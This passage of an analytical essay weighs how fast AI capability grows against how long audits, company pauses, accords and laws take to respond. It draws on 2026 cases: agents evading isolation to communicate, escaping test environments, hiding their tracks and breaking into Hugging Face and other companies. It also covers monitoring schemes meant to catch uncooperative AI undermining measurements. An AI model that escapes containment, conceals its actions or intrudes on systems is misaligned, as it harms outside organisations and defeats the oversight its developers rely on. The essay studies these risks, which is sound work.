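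The July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems is the best evidence on whether events could leave people with almost no part to play, but it is ambiguous. The agents were active for about five days, which was long enough for staff to intervene, but OpenAI's staff didn't because they didn't know about the attack. Slow detection explains the lack of intervention better than the agents' speed does.

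The premise that a future without human choices would be bad is the hardest to test. Grace and colleagues note that deliberate steering may have played little part in the survival of civilisations so far. A defender could reply that people made even the unplanned changes of the past, that their needs limited how bad the results could get, and that AI might remove this limit. The AI Impacts page also includes the objection that the argument applies to many technologies that don't seem worth worrying about. This objection is a good reason to doubt that speed alone would destroy humanity, but a weaker reason to doubt the narrower claim that people could lose control of particular systems.

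### How much notice a growth rate gives

Suppose people receive a warning when AI reaches some fraction w of the dangerous level of capability. If capability grows at a rate g, the time left is

notice = ln(1/w) / ln(1 + g)

This is the formula for the time to reach a fixed danger level, measured from the warning. If the warning comes at half the dangerous level, w is 0.5 and the notice equals the doubling time, which is 2.6 years at 30 percent a year, or seven months if capability doubles every seven months.

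| Warning comes at this share of the dangerous level | Notice at 30% a year | Notice if capability doubles every 7 months | Notice if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.8 years | 23 months | 13 months |
| 25% | 5.3 years | 14 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 7 months | 4 months |
| 90% | 5 months | 1 month | 18 days |

The formula can also show how early a warning has to come. If a response takes R years, people must start it by the time capability reaches (1 + g)^(−R) of the dangerous level. For a law that takes three years, that threshold is 46 percent at 30 percent growth, 3 percent if capability doubles every seven months, and 0.2 percent if it doubles every four. At the two faster rates, legislators would have to act when the danger looked remote and few voters would see a reason for the law.

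People have less time to respond if they notice the warning late or underestimate capability. Suppose time horizons double every seven months. If Claude Opus 4.6's true time horizon were 66 hours, the top of METR's interval, people who relied on the central estimate of 12 hours would be 17 months behind. They would notice a warning set at half the dangerous level more than a year late.

The formula doesn't suit the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by points instead of a percentage. If the index rises 14 points a year, a warning 10 points below the danger level would give about nine months' notice. If growth accelerates, a higher danger level leaves less notice, because each doubling takes less time than the last.

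### How long responses have taken

The table compares some real responses with the growth that would occur while people carried them out.

| Response | Dates | Time taken | Capability multiplies by, at 30% a year | Capability multiplies by, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR updates its tests for the newest models | May to November 2026 | 6 months | 1.14 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI rebuilds a service its agents had misused | late May to early July 2026 | about 6 weeks | 1.03 | 1.15 |
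| Outside researchers report on the Hugging Face break-in | 13 July to 26 August 2026 | 6 weeks | 1.03 | 1.15 |
| Six companies sign a voluntary accord after the break-in | 21 July to 29 September 2026 | 10 weeks | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| California passes its AI transparency law, SB 53 | January to September 2025 | 9 months | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| The EU's AI Act goes from proposal to law | April 2021 to August 2024 | 3.3 years | 2.4 | 50 |

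At 30 percent growth a year, all of these except the EU law take less time than one doubling of capability. If capability doubles every seven months, both laws take longer than that. Responses often happen one after another, so their times add up. A six-week investigation, ten weeks to reach an accord and nine months to pass a law take about 13 months in total, almost twice the seven months' notice that a warning at half the dangerous level would give.

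The repair shows that how long a fix lasts matters as well as how long it takes. According to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, agents began leaving notes for one another through an internal OpenAI service in May, and by late May they had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it in early July, but the repair lasted only days. On 8 July the agents found another way to exchange messages through the service. The six weeks in the table include any time before staff noticed the problem.

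Laws are slow partly because governments have grave powers and usually shouldn't use them hastily, as Amodei accepts in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But he argues that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Anthropic supported California's law and similar ones in New York and Illinois, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Amodei thought disclosure was the right first step when the risks were less clear, but he now wants mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. He worries that policymakers' early moves are at least a year behind AI's progress.

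### The warnings of 2026

People had warnings before July. In May, METR documented 44 incidents in which AI agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some had escaped from test environments or tried to cover their tracks. That same month, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test of its hacking abilities. Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal inquired about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. If capability was doubling every seven months, it rose by about half between the break-ins and their disclosure.

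OpenAI meant to keep the agents in a cybersecurity test isolated from one another. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, Fortune (2026) reported in August. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

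Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices without taking payment from the company. They concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July and did not cover earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs. Their investigation explained much of what the agents had done, but it couldn't establish whether OpenAI's new safeguards would stop them from doing it again.

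In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried after the July incident that a similar group of agents could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At 30 percent annual growth, capability would rise by only 14 to 30 percent in that time, so for that to happen the July agents would already have to be very close to the dangerous level. With a seven-month doubling time, capability would rise 1.8-fold to 3.3-fold. Amodei's 6-to-12-month estimate is a judgment, and he gave no measure of capability to support it.

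### OpenAI's pauses

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI first responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release and keeping its largest planned training run on hold while it tested smaller ones. It also restricted network access, isolated code that agents might misuse, and expanded monitoring. If an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed for the work it covers, and the new security standards significantly delayed research.

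In September, OpenAI paused training after its agents probed government websites in unexpected ways. This was its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. On 28 September, the company also halted the rollout of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

These pauses show that a company can act within days or weeks when it can decide alone. But they didn't settle what evidence should be enough to resume, or whether competitors should stop too. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) in early September that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc slowdowns. OpenAI later complained that it was making costly safety decisions without knowing whether other companies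 applied comparable standards.

### The White House accord

The first joint response came on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, in Infosecurity Magazine, describes the four layers of control that the two-page text commits companies to if they train and deploy the most advanced models: developers must monitor their models' abilities and alignment, an internal team must check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor must assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board must oversee everyone involved.

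The voluntary accord creates no new legal requirements. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they had not yet decided what an auditor should test or what result would count as a failure. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The accord does not limit the pace of development, so its controls could help companies notice problems sooner but would not give people more time to respond by slowing growth.

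### November's limits and delays

On 30 November OpenAI proposed standards that would limit AI development directly. Companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and these limits could change as safety techniques improved. To pass each capability threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The main criterion for the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the model.

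A limit of this kind makes the growth rate less important, because if developers actually stop at a threshold until their safeguards are ready, faster growth only means that they reach it sooner. But OpenAI did not settle who would enforce the limits or how much evidence would be enough, and it described how far AI should ultimately be allowed to go as a question for society. Kaplan of Anthropic also objected to OpenAI's preferred measure, perplexity, four days later.

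On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It has also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

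Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but it is less substantial compared with the growth rate. If capability doubles every seven months, one complete six-week standstill a year would reduce annual growth from 228 to 186 percent. To reduce it to 30 percent with pauses alone, developers would have to pause 78 percent of the time. Anthropic's delay isn't a complete standstill because it covers only pretraining, and a model's abilities can improve a great deal after that stage. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

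In the September essay, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Suppose the critical level is twice today's capability and the doubling time is seven months. Gaining one year would require slowing growth to about 55 percent a year, and gaining two, to 31 percent. Growth of about 30 percent a year would then be roughly the result of a successful slowdown, rather than the trend people have to cope with.

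Neither company has secured the agreement that such a slowdown would need. Altman said he agreed with Amodei about pacing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, but that agreement does not specify a pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators based inside companies. The law would also limit how far AI may speed up its own development and would control the overall pace. He still opposes stopping altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy of setting a good example from the front encourages other companies to race too.

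### Early-warning schemes

In an early-warning scheme, people decide in advance what to measure and what to do if the result crosses a threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes such thresholds. On 7 August, the company determined that its Astra model might have "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities, and it then extended its monitoring to all of the model's tool use.

A line is useful only if developers test often enough to notice that capability has crossed it before it is far past. If they test every six months, capability could be up to 14 percent past the line by the next test at 30 percent annual growth, 81 percent with a seven-month doubling time, and 183 percent with a four-month one. Developers therefore have to set the line low enough to leave at least that margin before the dangerous level, plus room for any growth while people respond.

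David Johnston, who built the EleutherAI model of cooperative and uncooperative AI, has sketched a scheme with three zones. In the green zone, the risk of AI taking over is low, measurements are reliable and there is margin to spare. The orange zone is a buffer where the risk is still low and measurable, but conditions have drifted and people need to act to get back to green. In the red zone, either the risk is too high or the measurements are failing. Johnston doesn't expect the scheme to detect red reliably, because uncooperative AI might by then be undermining the measurements. It is meant to give people a warning in orange, early enough to keep AI development from reaching red.

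The orange zone must therefore be wide enough to cover the time people need. Suppose, with invented figures, that the red zone begins when 10 percent of the AI work on building new models is uncooperative, and that this share is rising by two percentage points a year. If people need 18 months to measure and respond, the orange zone has to begin at 7 percent. If the share rises by four points a year, it has to begin at 4 percent, which is below the 5 percent Johnston estimates for today.

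The scheme works only if AI development starts in the green zone, and people need separate evidence for that. The hardest case is an AI system that behaves well almost all the time while waiting for a chance to act unnoticed. Johnston argues that as long as cooperative systems do nearly all the work, uncooperative ones would struggle to sabotage the research that could expose them. He also suggests auditing older models again as methods improve. If each new audit finds much more misbehaviour, people should trust the current measurements less. A rising count could also come from a more sensitive detector, so auditors would need to track its false alarms too. Because repeated audits examine older models, they give less warning when growth is fast.

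### Losing control slowly

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that even slow growth might not prevent loss of control. They observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of these roles, institutions will have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI system is hostile and each step is a small improvement. The losses could also reinforce one another, for instance if companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to influence the law.

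On this view, the notice formula fails because there is no single dangerous level of capability. If organisations handed AI 5 percent of the decisions people still made each year, people would have given up half of all decisions in about 14 years, even if capability had stopped growing at the start.

A slow loss of control leaves more chances to reverse it. Fourteen years is enough time to pass several laws, and people could use AI systems that work for them to find out where they are losing influence. But more time doesn't by itself ease the competition that drives people to hand decisions to AI. Extra time would help most if governments tracked this handover, for example by measuring how many automated decisions a person can still overturn, and agreed beforehand when to intervene.

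### Adoption as the limit

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a more optimistic conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products as separate stages. Adoption is slow because people have to change how they work, and it is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity took decades to raise factories' productivity because owners first had to redesign their factories. If AI follows the same pattern, even a capability that doubles every seven months would change society gradually. People could keep control by familiar means, such as audits, monitoring and strict limits on what a system can access.

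Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. World output has not taken off, and the agents did little economic damage. Most of OpenAI's repairs after July were ordinary security engineering, such as isolating untrusted code and removing unnecessary permissions.

However, the agents in the Hugging Face incident reached another company's systems from a test that OpenAI was running itself, so the incident didn't depend on adoption by customers. AI companies also adopt their own models much faster than other businesses do, and Anthropic already relies on AI to write most of its code. Slow adoption keeps hospitals and banks from relying on AI too soon, but it doesn't protect them from an agent that breaks in from outside. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that hospitals and banks already defend themselves against human attackers and can use AI to strengthen those defences. The remaining disagreement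 would be about whether defenders can fix weaknesses as fast as AI agents learn to exploit them.
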